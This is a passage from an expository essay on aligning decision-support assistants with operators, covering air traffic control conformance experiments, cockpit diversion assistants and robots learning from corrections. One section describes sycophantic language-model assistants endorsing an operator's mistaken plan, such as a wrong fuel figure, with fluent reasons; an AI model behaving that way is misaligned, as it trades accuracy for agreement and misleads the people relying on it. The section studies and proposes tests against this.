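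The choice of attributes again raises the question of whose goals count. Whether to search for more casualties or stay with those already found is a real professional dilemma, so an assistant could reasonably follow the medic it serves. It should not follow the medic's preferences about merit or affiliation, because a wounded enemy has a claim to treatment that no medic's preference can cancel. Researchers still have good reason to measure these preferences, since medics will have them whether or not anyone measures them. A designer should set how the assistant treats merit and affiliation the same way for every medic, and match the individual medic only where professional standards leave the choice open.

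Herrmann (2026) argues in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* that handing over every kind of decision to a system would require almost perfect agreement on values. Delegating one specific kind of decision can be the best choice despite significant misalignment, if the system is more accurate than the person or can do things the person cannot. A medic with forty casualties might sensibly accept a system whose priorities differ somewhat from the medic's own, because thirty of the casualties would otherwise have to wait.

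Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) ran its own trials with DARPA's methods in October 2025. According to Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, published in March 2026, participants judged whether to delegate to a "medic" and learned only afterwards that it was an AI system. The analysis was still to come. The American programme has moved into a second phase, which adds cybersecurity and, according to Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, aims at delegation with the human "off the loop". No medic would then review individual decisions, so if the software had copied a medic's preference for their own unit, it would keep applying that preference when choosing which casualties wait for treatment.

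## Choosing between the operator's way and the best-scoring way

The battlefield triage researchers tried to match an assistant to a medic's values, but an assistant can also match the way an operator works. If the captain always flies around the upwind side of a storm, her assistant could learn the habit and propose that route. Or it could score every available route on time, fuel and turbulence and propose the one with the best score. She will probably find the first suggestion easier to accept, but the second may be better. Air traffic control researchers have studied this choice since the early 2010s using conflicts, in which two aircraft are on course to pass too close to each other.

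### Matching the answer and matching the reasons

Strategic conformance has two parts, and an assistant can match the operator on one but not the other. Westin (2017), in *Strategic Conformance*, calls the solution the product and the reasoning behind it the process. Suppose the assistant proposes the upwind route because it is four minutes shorter tonight, while the captain wants it because storms drift downwind and she likes extra room. The product matches but the process does not, so they will disagree on a night when the downwind route is shorter. Conversely, an assistant that reasons exactly as she does may propose the other route because it has a newer radar picture.

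The operator usually sees only the assistant's answers, not its reasoning. Westin points out that people routinely infer colleagues' and machines' reasons from their results, so a run of familiar answers leads them to assume familiar reasoning. This assumption makes operators quick to accept suggestions, but it can also lead a crew to trust an assistant whose priorities no one has tested. Westin expects matching the operator's answers to help most where no agreed standard identifies the best one. Where such a standard exists, he expects more from matching the operator's reasoning, since a machine can apply the operator's own criteria more consistently than the operator does.

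Conflict resolution in air traffic control mostly lacks an agreed best answer. If aircraft A and B are crossing at right angles at the same speed, a controller can turn A behind B, turn B behind A, turn one of them ahead of the other, or turn both slightly. Any of these can keep them apart. Westin compares controllers' solutions in three ways:

| Yardstick | What counts as the same solution |
|---|---|
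| Solution parameters | The controller instructs the same number of aircraft, then the same aircraft, with the same type, direction and size of change |
| Control problem | The first aircraft instructed goes behind the other both times, or in front both times |
| Solution geometry | The same aircraft ends up ahead, whichever one the controller instructed |

Turning aircraft A behind aircraft B and turning B ahead of A produce the same geometry, but they are different solutions because a different aircraft turns. An assistant can therefore match a controller on one measure and differ on another, so its designer has to find out which measure the controller cares about.

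### An experiment with disguised replays

MUFASA (Multidimensional Framework for Advanced SESAR Automation), a European project, investigated whether air traffic controllers would accept advice from a machine that solved problems exactly as they did. No such machine existed, so the researchers faked one. *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2013) reports results from 16 professional controllers, and Westin's thesis gives the full method.

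The controllers worked at Shannon in Ireland. Twelve handled en-route traffic, three were finishing en-route training, and one worked in a tower. They averaged only 2.5 years of experience. In the first week they worked by hand through two-minute simulator scenarios, each with one conflict planted among other traffic. All aircraft flew at the same level, so controllers could change only heading and speed. A display called the solution space diagram showed them which changes would be safe.

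The researchers spent the next two weeks preparing suggestions. In the fourth week the controllers faced the same conflicts, but with the map rotated and the waypoints renamed. This time a supposedly automated adviser proposed a solution to each conflict, and the controller had 15 seconds to accept or reject it. Half of the suggestions were the controller's own solutions from the first week. The other half came from colleagues who had solved the same conflict safely but chosen a different aircraft, or a different type or direction of change. In interviews afterwards, the controllers said they had not recognised their own solutions.

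| Response to 512 suggestions | Controller's own solution | Colleague's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 75.0% (76.2% by another count) | 56.6% |
| Agreement rating, in standard deviations from the average | +0.23 | −0.23 |
| Average response time | 4.9 seconds | 5.9 seconds |

Controllers accepted their own solutions about a third more often than a colleague's, agreed with them more, and answered a second sooner. All three differences were statistically significant.

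Traffic had nearly as large an effect on acceptance. Controllers accepted 74.6% of suggestions in busy scenarios and 57.0% in quiet ones. Westin suggests that controllers under time pressure may have stopped evaluating the advice early, or that they may have judged it properly throughout and used the quiet scenarios to try out alternatives. Either way, the acceptance rate depends on workload as well as on how well the advice matches the operator, so it is weak evidence of alignment by itself.

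MUFASA's design also limits what it can show, because both kinds of suggestion came from competent people and both worked. It compared a controller's own way with a colleague's and did not test a better one. It also matched suggestions only to what the controller did, because a recording of a turn does not contain the reasons for it.

### Why controllers rejected their own solutions

Controllers rejected 61 of the 256 replays of their own work, or 23.8%, according to TU Delft's project web page, *Studying factors underlying automation acceptance*. Westin's thesis gives the number as 64, or 25%, which fits its overall totals. The project team suggested that controllers may solve the same conflict differently at different times, or that they may distrust advice from any outside source, human or machine. Westin, Borst and Hilburn tested both explanations on 14 Swedish controllers in *An Empirical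 Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* (2015), and the thesis adds an analysis of the original Irish recordings.

In the recordings, controllers often solved the same conflict in different ways. Each Irish controller faced each planted conflict four times in the first week, and Westin counted a controller as consistent if at least three of the four solutions matched. When he compared which aircraft the controller instructed and the type and direction of the change, only one of the 16 controllers was consistent in one scenario, and no more than five were in any scenario. Yet each replay reproduced all of those details from a single run.

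Controllers looked more consistent on broader measures. Eleven of the 14 Swedish controllers, including all five experienced ones, made the same choice in at least three of four cases about whether to send the aircraft they instructed behind the other one or in front of it. However, a controller who tossed a coin each time would have a 62.5% chance of doing the same, so about nine of the 14 would be expected to do so by luck. Ten of the 14 gave the same solution all four times by at least one measure, which is harder to do by luck, although using several measures makes a lucky match more likely.

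Inconsistency is therefore a plausible explanation for the rejected replays. It also makes the accepted ones more surprising, because if controllers vary the details this much, many must have accepted a solution they would not have chosen that day.

The evidence on distrust is much weaker. The five experienced Swedish controllers received suggestions labeled as coming from either another controller or automation, and they accepted 19 of the 20. The one rejected suggestion was a replay of the controller's own solution, labeled as automation. With only one rejection, the test was unlikely to reveal a bias. In a later questionnaire, the controllers rated the solutions labeled as human as slightly safer and more like their own, although the solutions were identical. Two of the five also reported accepting suggestions they disagreed with. These controllers seem unlikely to refuse advice in general,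 but five people are too few to draw conclusions about the profession.

The follow-up also raised the possibility that an operator's way of working depends partly on the screen. Nine trainees used two versions of the solution space diagram. They accepted 14 of 18 suggestions based on their own style and 12 of 18 based on a colleague's. Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2016) report in *Automation Transparency and Personalized Decision Support* that this difference was not significant. The fuller version showed the safe speeds and headings together, and some trainees made more speed changes with it. The researchers had recorded the trainees' style on the plainer version, so the suggestions based on that style may no longer have matched how they worked. A company that changes its displays might have to learn its operators' preferences again.

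### Personal, average and optimised models

MAHALO (Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation), a later European project, replaced the replays with models. *Learning for Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023) describes trials with 36 operational controllers in Italy and Sweden, although its abstract gives 35. The detailed results are in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution* (Westin, Borst and colleagues), which reports 34 participants but analyses only 32 because the data for two were faulty.

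Each controller began by solving 36 conflicts by hand: six scenarios, six times each. In their plans for the project, Nunes, Borst and colleagues (2021), in *Human-interpretable Input for Machine Learning in Tactical Air Traffic Control*, chose supervised learning, which learns to reproduce examples, to imitate controllers. For the optimised model they chose reinforcement learning, which improves by trial and error against a score. The researchers ended up with three kinds of model:

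- **Group-average.** A neural network studied images of the solution space diagram and learned to predict which of 16 ranges of heading change controllers would choose. The Italian version learned from 720 solutions. The Swedish version learned from 1,296, including the Italian ones.
- **Personalised.** The same method did not work for individuals, because one person's solutions were too few to train a stable network. The researchers instead looked for patterns in how each controller had solved each repeated conflict, and built the personal models from those. Each pattern rested on six solutions.
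- **Optimised.** This model used no data from controllers. It started from a formula that treats other aircraft as repelling and the destination as attracting, like electric charges. A learning program then adjusted how far ahead the formula looked and how much separation it aimed for, with the goals of keeping aircraft apart and detours short.

Four to six weeks later, the controllers supervised software that handled routine traffic and proposed a turn for each conflict. They ran two scenarios nine times each, once for every combination of the three models and three levels of display transparency. The lowest level showed only a line for the proposed heading. The middle level added the solution space diagram, and the highest added a short text that included the model's target separation. Controllers could accept the turn, nudge it or change it, and those in Sweden could also reject it.

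| Trial | Separation the optimised model aimed for | Which suggestions controllers agreed with more |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, scenario A | 6.6 nautical miles | Optimised, over personalised and group-average |
| Italy, scenario B | 7.7 nautical miles | No overall difference |
| Sweden, scenario A | 10.7 nautical miles | Personalised and optimised, over group-average |
| Sweden, scenario B | 10.5 nautical miles | Personalised and group-average, over optimised |

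The personalised model was never the only top performer, and its clearest failure was in Italy's scenario A. When controllers there adjusted suggestions, they changed the resulting separation by an average of 1.62 nautical miles for the personalised model, which was based on them, three times the 0.54 for the optimised model, which was not. In Sweden's scenario A the order was reversed, with averages of 0.70 for personalised suggestions and 2.02 for optimised ones.

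Westin and colleagues attribute the uneven results partly to unstable personal models, since most controllers varied their choice of aircraft, direction and separation. The optimised model also behaved very differently in the two countries because the researchers had given it different options. In Italy it proposed small turns early and left little spare separation, while in Sweden it waited much longer and aimed for about twice the usual five-mile minimum. Both versions were optimal by their own settings, so a controller who rejects the best-scoring solution may disagree with how it was scored.

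Much of the disagreement seems to depend on how much separation a controller prefers. The researchers split the controllers by whether their usual separation was close to the optimised model's target or further away. In Italy's scenario B, with the full explanation on display, the typical controller in the closer group didn't change the separation, while the typical controller in the other group changed it by 2.57 nautical miles. Seven measures in four trials at three display levels give 84 such comparisons, of which about four would look significant by chance. Eleven did, ten of them in the expected direction, so the pattern is probably real, though any single result could be due to chance. Cocchioni and colleagues therefore recommend personalising separation distance, and they found no added benefit in copying the group's average.

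Greater transparency had no overall effect, though acceptance trended lower. Once the text revealed the target separation, controllers could see when it differed from what they wanted. Cocchioni and colleagues conclude that highly personalised suggestions with little transparency brought the greatest benefits, and that a system doing the right thing does not need to be transparent. That conclusion goes too far, because controllers' agreement does not establish that a system is doing the right thing, and they most need an explanation when it is not. If the added text led controllers to reject a separation they did not want, it was useful.

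### From acceptance to better outcomes

The case for copying the operator's way rests on three premises:

1. Operators accept suggestions that resemble their own practice.
2. They use the advice they accept.
3. The advice they use improves outcomes.

There is moderate evidence that operators are more likely to accept an assistant's advice when it resembles their own way of working. MUFASA found a clear effect, the follow-up found a small effect that could have been due to chance, and MAHALO found that the effect depended on the scenario and on how the researchers built the models. The effect is probably real when the assistant captures what the operator cares about, which is hard to learn from a few dozen examples.

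In these simulators, accepting advice meant using it, because pressing the button carried out the turn. Accepting individual suggestions is different from agreeing to use an assistant at all, and Westin notes that nobody had yet established a link between the two. The larger decision matters because controllers' resistance had blocked several earlier tools for resolving conflicts.

None of these experiments shows that the advice improved outcomes. A MUFASA controller who accepted a replay got the same turn they had already made without help, so there was little to gain except time. Westin expects the benefit of a conformal assistant to come from operators' willingness to use a system that has other advantages. He does not expect its individual solutions to be better than the operator's.

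The more a suggestion resembles what the operator would have done anyway, the more likely she is to accept it, but the less difference it makes. To improve her choice, the assistant has to suggest something different, and then it can no longer rely on resemblance to persuade her.

A copy can still save time when the operator has twenty aircraft to watch, and it may be steadier than the person it copies. Westin describes bootstrapping models, which turn an expert's judgments into a fixed rule and apply it the same way every time. An assistant that captured how a controller works when rested could help the same controller at the end of a night shift. To show this, researchers would have to compare the quality of decisions with and without the assistant, which is harder than counting accepted suggestions.

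### The missing second opinion

An assistant that copies its operator will also copy her errors. Westin considers this a serious weakness of strategic conformance and credits the objection to Kirwan and Flynn, who raised it about CORA, a EUROCONTROL tool built around controllers' own strategies.

A simple calculation shows what is lost when an assistant copies its operator. Suppose an operator chooses between two courses of action and picks the wrong one 10% of the time. One assistant copies her perfectly. Another is wrong equally often, but its errors are unrelated to hers.

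| In 100 decisions | Assistant that copies her | Independent assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 90 | 81 |
| She is wrong, and the assistant disagrees | 0 | 9 |
| She is right, and the assistant disagrees | 0 | 9 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 1 |

The copying assistant never warns the operator of a mistake, while the independent one disagrees with her 18 times and is right in half of those cases. If she settles the disagreements by tossing a coin, she gets 9 of the 18 wrong, plus the one that both missed, for a total of 10 errors, as many as before. If she settles two thirds of them correctly, her errors fall to 7. A second opinion from an equally fallible source is therefore worth having only if the operator can work out who is right more often than chance. To do that, she needs the assistant's reasons and enough time to weigh them.

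An assistant that copies the operator may leave her worse off than having no assistant. When it agrees with her, she may take this as independent confirmation and skip a check she would otherwise have made. The assistant would still score very well on a scale that measures only acceptance.

Real assistants fall somewhere between these extremes. One trained on the decisions of a whole profession might catch an individual's mistake but would repeat any mistake that everyone in the profession makes. The optimised MAHALO model did not learn from controllers, so it was less likely to reproduce their habits, but it could not account for anything its designers left out of the score.

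### Following the operator within limits

Few researchers now argue that a system should simply imitate the operator. Westin argues that a conformal system should never propose something unsafe just to match the operator's style, and that when her usual solution is unsuitable, the system should advise against it and give reasons for an alternative. In their guidelines, Cocchioni and colleagues similarly recommend that the system look for the best solution, adjust it to the operator's preferences where feasible, and explain why when it goes against them.

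One way to build this is to remove any option that breaks a hard limit, as the diversion assistant did with airport C, and then apply the operator's preference to the remaining options. For the captain and the storm, the software would compare her usual upwind route with the best-scoring one. If hers takes only two minutes longer, it would propose hers. If hers takes nine minutes longer, it would propose the shorter route and show her the nine-minute difference. Somebody has to set the threshold between two and nine minutes, and crews should know what it is. This design lets the captain follow her habit unless it adds too much time, in which case she sees the delay.

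Nunes and colleagues proposed a hybrid of the conformal and optimised models. Averaging the operator's and the optimiser's answers can be dangerous. If a controller would avoid a conflict by turning an aircraft 20 degrees left and the optimiser would turn it 20 degrees right, the average would keep it flying straight into the conflict. It is safer to include the operator's preference in the optimiser's calculation. For example, a controller could set a preferred separation of eight miles, and the optimiser could look for the shortest path that provides it.

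Conformance could also change over time. In the 2015 follow-up, Westin and colleagues suggested that a new assistant could start by closely matching each operator, then gradually move towards better solutions as trust grows, acting as a kind of trainer. This might make a difficult introduction easier, but the assistant would gain trust by agreeing with operators and then use it to change their habits. Westin warns that conformance can raise acceptance regardless of how well a system performs. Operators should at least know that the assistant is changing and in what direction, because otherwise it would break their expectations just as they had begun to rely on them.

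An assistant can also give no advice. The solution space diagram shows every safe heading and speed, and controllers choose among them in their own way, so the assistant doesn't need to imitate individual styles to preserve them. The diagram can also reveal options the controller had not considered. But a busy controller gets no help deciding which option to take, and no warning if the chosen one is poor.

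In some jobs, individual styles are a problem. Air traffic controllers work in pairs and hand traffic over to one another, so each needs to understand what the other is doing. Westin suggests that many workplaces, including the flight deck, may be better off with uniform methods. An assistant tuned to the captain's habits could surprise the first officer, who has to monitor the same flight. For a two-pilot crew, it may be better to base the assistant on the airline's standard procedure than on either pilot's habits.

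### Language models that agree with a flawed plan

An assistant built on a language model can copy its operator without having learned her style, because she tells it her plan. Sycophancy is the tendency of such models to agree with a user at the expense of accuracy. A sycophantic assistant follows whatever the operator has just said, including a mistake she would not normally make, whereas a strategically conformal assistant follows the way she usually solves a problem. The solutions replayed in MUFASA had at least worked once before.

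The captain in the earlier example misread pounds of fuel as kilograms. If she asks which airports are within reach, the assistant can calculate from the true fuel figure and leave out C. If she writes, "We have plenty of fuel for C, so confirm that C is best," a sycophantic model may agree and add fluent reasons about maintenance and onward connections. Similarly, if a doctor asks for a second opinion on a scan but mentions that it looks normal, the model may repeat his opinion in more polished language.

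Training can encourage this behaviour because developers tune language models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people often like answers that agree with them. An operating company could worsen the problem by tuning an assistant to raise its acceptance rate, since the easiest way to raise it is to agree with the operator.

A buyer can test for sycophancy by giving the assistant the same case in several versions. The operator states no opinion in one version, proposes a plan that experts have judged wrong in another, and proposes the right plan in a third. The most important figure is how often a correct answer in the neutral version becomes wrong when the operator proposes the wrong plan. The version with the right plan matters too, because an assistant that objected to everything would otherwise pass. The test should also include an operator who repeats a wrong claim more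 firmly, as a tired senior doctor might.

Designers can also keep the operator's plan from influencing the assistant's answer. Cocchioni and colleagues recommend giving advice before the operator has decided. Westin reports other researchers' concern that operators may accept early advice without thinking the problem through. A design could avoid both problems by having the operator commit to a plan while the assistant works out its own answer without seeing it, then showing the two side by side. A controller with two minutes to a conflict may not have time for this, but a crew choosing a diversion airport or a doctor reviewing a scan often would. Separate software should check the hard limits, using measured fuel rather than the figure the captain typed.

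## Letting the operator correct a suggestion

When the crew's plan differs from the assistant's, often most of the suggestion is sound and the crew want to change only one part. A correction is any input an operator uses to bring a suggestion closer to what she intends. A good correction gives her a better plan in the time she has. It also gives the assistant information it lacked, so that she does not have to repeat the correction.

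### Five forms of correction

Suppose the assistant ranks airport A first and the crew disagree. They could respond in at least five ways. The times below are rough estimates for a cockpit.

| Correction | Example | Time | What the assistant can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject the suggestion | "Not A" | One press | Something about A is wrong |
| Pick another option | B instead of A | One press, after reading the list | B is better than A tonight |
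| Edit the plan | Fly to A, but around the upwind side of the storm | Perhaps half a minute | What the crew want in that part of the plan |
| Add a limit | No landing in a crosswind above 20 knots | A few seconds, with a dedicated control | A boundary for every option, including ones not yet listed |
| State the aim or reason | "We need a hospital" or "A's runway is blocked" | A few seconds, plus time to check that the assistant took it correctly | Why the crew disagree |

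Rejecting a suggestion is quick but doesn't show the assistant what was wrong with it. If the crew reject an airport because of its wind, the next one suggested may be just as windy. Choosing another airport from the assistant's list is almost as quick and more informative, because it settles the immediate plan and shows which of two known options the crew prefer. This works only if the list includes an airport the crew want.

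An edit can also show how strongly the operator disagrees. When Italian controllers in the MAHALO trials adjusted a proposed turn, the size of the change showed how much separation they wanted, which a rejection would not have done. But edits have side effects. A captain who drags the route around the storm also makes the flight longer and burns more fuel, so the assistant has to work out which of these changes she wanted.

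A new limit is the safest correction for software to act on because it can only remove options, so it can't add one that breaks the fuel reserve. But it can remove too many. If A has closed and the crew rule out strong crosswinds, which removes B, the list may be empty. The assistant should then show which limit removed each airport, so that the crew can relax their own limit without changing the fuel reserve.

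Operators take about as long to state an aim as a reason, but the assistant should respond to each differently. "We need a hospital" is an aim that changes the crew's priorities, so the assistant should weigh every airport differently until landing. If the crew says "A's runway is blocked", the assistant should update its information about that airport and keep the same priorities. An assistant that confuses aims with reasons will correct the current ranking but get the next one wrong.

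Under time pressure, designers can let the operator make a quick correction first and give the reason once the workload has dropped.

### Stating an aim: COMBI

COMBI, the prototype diversion assistant introduced at the start, relies mainly on the crew stating an aim. Gatti (2021), in *Human Autonomy Teaming From Interaction to Collaboration*, gives the reasoning of its developer, the French aerospace and defence company Thales. Military operators have high-level intentions in mind when they choose a speed, a route or a way around a threat, but no system takes those intentions as an input. Operators have to translate them into settings, one function at a time, and each new intelligent system adds more settings to tune. COMBI, short for the French for "bidirectional communication", lets the operator state the intention, and the software translates it into settings.

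HAIKU, a European research project that ran from 2022 to 2025, adapted the idea for airliners. *Optimizing Decision Making in Aviation* (Hentati, Letouze and colleagues) describes an early version with three intentions, which are passenger comfort, airline profitability and "pilot cognitive comfort" (sparing the crew mental effort). The pilot ranks them on a triangle. The assistant then generates routes to suit that ranking and scores each route on all three intentions to show the trade-offs. The pilot does not rank safety. The screen shows it as a grey bar fixed at 100%, and every route must meet conditions such as the minimum legal fuel.

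In the diversion, a crew who put passenger comfort first would probably see B move above A, because fewer people would spend the night in a terminal. If they put their own cognitive comfort first, A's short flight and calm wind should return it to the top. The crew can reorder the whole list by ranking their intentions, without editing a formula. This ranking is coarse, however, because three intentions have only six possible orders, and an order does not show how many extra minutes the crew would fly to spare a passenger a night away from home.

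The researchers compared three kinds of assistance, based on EASA's levels:

- At 1B, decision support, the assistant offered three routes that served the first intention as well as possible.
- At 2A, cooperation, it offered a single route when the threat was minor, and otherwise worked as at 1B.
- At 2B, collaboration, it offered two routes. One spread the losses on the other two intentions as evenly as possible, and the other weighed those losses against the gain on the first.

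The two routes at 2B can differ a lot. Suppose the first gains 30 points of passenger comfort and loses 10 on each of the other two intentions, while the second gains 12 points of comfort and loses 1 and 3 on the others. The first spreads its losses evenly but gains only 1.5 points for every point it loses. The second gains 3 points for every point it loses, so it is the better compromise, even though it improves passenger comfort less.

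Six airline pilots, who averaged 9,045 flying hours, thought aloud as they worked through a mock-up of a flight from Marseille to Munich in four kinds of weather. They rated all three versions above 5 out of 10 for usefulness compared with being alone in the cockpit. They found 1B the most useful, followed by 2B and then 2A, although the researchers had expected each step up in collaboration to improve decisions. They also found 2B the least usable. Their trust in AI averaged 2.75 out of 5 and did not change noticeably. They understood passenger comfort and profitability easily but had trouble judging pilot cognitive comfort, which the researchers think calls for training.

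Pilots decided fastest at 2A, but Hentati and colleagues suspect that some accepted the single route simply because it was there. A fast decision may mean that the crew had no alternatives to compare. The speed that *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* reports for COMBI also calls for caution, because it covers only the calculation. The crew still have to set their intentions, read the results and choose.

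Because they come from six pilots using a mock-up, these results are useful mainly for improving the design. They support giving crews several options to correct from, and they show that an intention works only if pilots know how the software interprets it. *Human-AI Teaming for Cockpit Assistance* (dos Reis, Villani and colleagues, 2024) describes the next steps as simulations with pilots and a hazard analysis that treats crew and assistant as one system. Such an analysis can find dangers that arise from the interaction between the two, such as the assistant still showing routes for an old intention after the crew has changed it.

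### Correcting the assistant's picture of the crew

An assistant may pursue the right goals for a task the operator is not doing. In the 1990s the US Army's Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, a five-year, $80 million programme, dealt with this problem in an attack and scout helicopter. Its software estimated what the two pilots were doing and rearranged their displays to match. If it inferred that they had met an unexpected threat, it might replace navigation symbols with threat symbols, zoom the map in and bring up a sensor page. A wrong estimate could therefore disrupt several displays at once.

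The designers gave each pilot four small illuminated buttons that showed the current estimate in words. According to Miller (1999), in *User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface*, the buttons displayed the mission context and the most important task of the pilot, the copilot and the associate. A pilot who saw a wrong entry could press the button and enter the right task. That one correction could fix every display that depended on the estimate, whereas correcting the displays one by one would leave the mistaken estimate in place to disrupt them again.

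Eight pilots tested the system in a full-mission simulator, flying half their missions with the associate and half with the same advanced equipment but no associate. They rated the usefulness of the four buttons between 4.0 and 4.4 out of 5, where 4 meant "of considerable use", although some complained that they had too little training with them. The only task for which the software estimated intent in this trial was reacting to an unexpected threat. Pilots said it frequently recognised that task when it should, but that it also switched to the task now and then, or seldom, when they meant to carry on past the threat.

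The pilots tolerated these mistakes. They could have turned off any display function, but all eight left everything on during the full missions. Their workload ratings fell from 57 points without the associate to 46 with it. Miller suggests that the buttons and the system's predictability may have made pilots more forgiving. This is plausible, but nobody flew with the associate but without the buttons, so the trial cannot separate the buttons' effect from that of the rest of the system.

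The diversion assistant could show a similar line above its ranking: "Diverting for weather, no medical emergency, both runways open." A crew who know that A's runway is blocked could find and fix the false entry before disputing the ranking. The correction would also give the assistant the reason A is wrong, which it could not infer from their choice of B.

### What one choice can teach

Most corrections come without a reason, so an assistant that learns from them has to infer one. Suppose that in the scored diversion, the assistant considers only two values of w, the extra minutes of flying worth accepting to spare one passenger the night. It gives w = 0.1 a probability of 0.7 and w = 0.5 a probability of 0.3. In the earlier table, where lower scores are better, A scores 18 and B scores 27 at w = 0.1, while A scores 50 and B scores 35 at w = 0.5.

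People do not always choose the option with the lower cost, so the assistant uses a logistic rule:

P(crew choose B) = 1 / (1 + exp[0.1 × (cost of B − cost of A)])

If the costs are equal, the crew are equally likely to choose either airport. The larger the difference, the more likely they are to choose the one with the lower cost. The sensitivity, 0.1, determines how quickly that probability rises with the difference.

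The crew now pick B over A. If w is 0.1, B costs 9 more than A and the rule gives that choice a probability of 0.289. If w is 0.5, B costs 15 less and the probability is 0.818. Bayes' rule multiplies the starting probability of each value of w by the matching figure, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

| | w = 0.1 | w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability at the start | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Probability of choosing B | 0.289 | 0.818 |
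| Product of the two | 0.202 | 0.245 |
| Probability after one choice of B | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Probability after a second such choice | 0.23 | 0.77 |

One correction is enough to change the assistant's advice. Its average estimate of w rises from 0.22 to 0.32, passing 0.25, where the ranking flips, so it would now put B first. The second choice should be made on a separate occasion. If the crew only confirm B on another screen, the assistant should count both as one decision.

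The result depends heavily on the sensitivity, which the designer has to choose or estimate. With a sensitivity of 1, the assistant assumes the crew will almost never pick the costlier airport, so a single choice of B raises the probability of w = 0.5 from 0.3 to more than 0.999. With a sensitivity of 0.01, it assumes their choices are nearly random, so the same choice raises the probability only to about 0.33.

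### When the crew had another reason

Suppose the crew chose B because they had heard on the radio that A's runway was blocked. The formula cannot represent a blocked runway, so the calculation is unchanged and the assistant concludes that the crew probably care a great deal about stranded passengers. Next month, with both runways open, it will rank B first for a captain who would rather land early at A. If A's runway is blocked twice, the assistant will become more confident in its mistaken conclusion.

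Tracking its uncertainty does not help the assistant, because it considers only different values of w, and the true explanation is not among them. The crew's choice of B does not even look odd, because the assistant had assigned B a probability of 0.7 × 0.289 + 0.3 × 0.818, or about 0.45, before the crew chose.

A longer list of factors would cover some of these cases. The German Aerospace Centre has studied how pilots choose an alternate airport, and Paul, González Cabeza and Schmitz name distance, fuel on arrival and stopping margin among the criteria. But no list will include everything a crew might hear on the radio, so the assistant also needs a way to avoid learning too much from a correction.

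### Learning only what the person meant to correct

Robotics researchers have studied how people correct a robot arm by pushing it while it works. Most robots treat a push as a disturbance. They give way, then return to their original path as soon as the person lets go. Bajcsy and colleagues proposed in 2017 that the robot should instead treat the push as evidence that its objective is wrong. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) develops that work and reports two user studies.

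The robot plans a path by scoring features such as the cup's height above the table and its tilt. When someone pushes the arm, the software bends the planned path in the direction of the push and calculates how the features change. It then adjusts the weights and plans the rest of the movement again. If each weight is a cost, the rule is

new weight = old weight − α × (feature on the corrected path − feature on the planned path)

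where α sets the size of the step. If a push lowers the cup from 40 to 30 centimetres above the table, the difference is −10, so the cost of height goes up by 10α and the robot keeps the cup lower from then on. Because the change is to the objective, it would also keep the cup lower over a second table.

In the first study, ten people corrected a robot that carried a cup at the wrong angle, too high or over a laptop. They corrected it for less time and with less force when it learned from their pushes than when it returned to its old path. They rated its understanding of what they wanted at 5.10 on a seven-point scale, against 1.70 for the robot that did not learn. But they did not find it more predictable. One participant thought that a hard enough push sometimes made the robot "fall into another mode". An assistant that learns during a flight could puzzle its crew in the same way unless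 it shows them what it has changed.

Someone who pushes the arm down towards the table may also tilt the cup by accident, and a robot that learns from every feature will then learn to tilt it. The remedy is to update only the feature that the push changed most. In a comparison with twelve people, updating one feature at a time led to fewer adjustments in the wrong direction, and to better results when both height and tilt needed correcting. When only the height was wrong, the robot learned the right tilt more accurately but the right height less accurately.

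These studies used simple tasks, and the experimenters told participants which path to aim for. The results therefore show how well people could teach the robot a given objective, not how well the robot could discover a person's own objective. The remedy would also have limited value in the diversion. Moving from A to B changes the flying time, the wind, the fuel on arrival and the number of stranded passengers. If the assistant learned only from the biggest change, it might adjust only the weight it gives to passengers. That would limit the damage, but the assistant would still be drawing a conclusion about passengers from a choice that had nothing to do with them.

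### Corrections that the model cannot explain

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) addresses the case in which the person's reason for a correction is missing from the robot's model. For every correction, the robot estimates which explanation fits best and whether any of them fits well. It measures how well an explanation fits with a number called β, which plays the same role as the sensitivity of 0.1 in the logistic rule. A β of zero describes someone acting at random, and a very large β describes someone who acts almost perfectly according to the model. Most methods fix β in advance, but this one estimates it from the person's behaviour. If β is low under every explanation, the model is probably missing something.

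For a push, the software compares the force the person used with the smallest force that would have changed the modelled features in the same way:

β = k / (2λ × (actual force² − smallest sufficient force²))

Here k is the number of dimensions in which the person can apply force, and λ is the model's penalty on effort. Suppose k/2λ equals 1 and the squared force of a push is 4. If 3.9 would have been enough, β is 10 and the push fits the model well. If 1 would have been enough, β is only a third. The model then leaves much of the person's effort unexplained, perhaps because they were trying to keep a cup upright and the robot tracks only its height.

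The robot then scales its learning to match. The researchers used sample pushes whose purpose they knew to learn which values of β go with explained and unexplained corrections. The robot updates fully after a push that is almost certainly explained and not at all after one that is almost certainly unexplained. In their example, a robot with a fixed β misread pushes meant to keep the cup upright, learned false weights for height and began to move erratically. A robot that estimated β moved smoothly and learned little from the same kind of push. It still did not learn to keep the cup upright, because nothing in its model described that.

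A simplified version of this test shows that it would help little in the diversion. Suppose the assistant starts with a 20% probability that the crew's reason lies outside its model, in which case the crew are equally likely to choose A or B. When they choose B, that probability rises only to about 22%. The probability of w = 0.5 rises to 0.49 instead of 0.55, so the assistant makes a slightly smaller mistake. Now suppose the crew instead choose airport D over A, and D takes 30 extra minutes and strands 90 passengers. D is worse than A on both counts, so no sensible value of w can explain the choice, and the probability of an outside reason rises to about 56%.

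Bobu and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. A person may want something that the model doesn't include and still give a correction that fits the model quite well, especially if the model is flexible. They expect a robot to overcome this only by seeing many varied corrections, until no single explanation fits them all. Someone working beside a robot arm might provide enough corrections in an afternoon, but crews divert so seldom that an assistant would have to wait too long for them.

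It is simpler to ask the crew why they picked B. The assistant could offer a few buttons, such as "airport problem", "weather", "passengers" and "other". If the crew press "airport problem", it can mark A as unavailable and leave w unchanged. The assistant should wait to ask until the crew have time to answer, and if they never do, it should make no lasting change to what it has learned.

### Corrections in plain language

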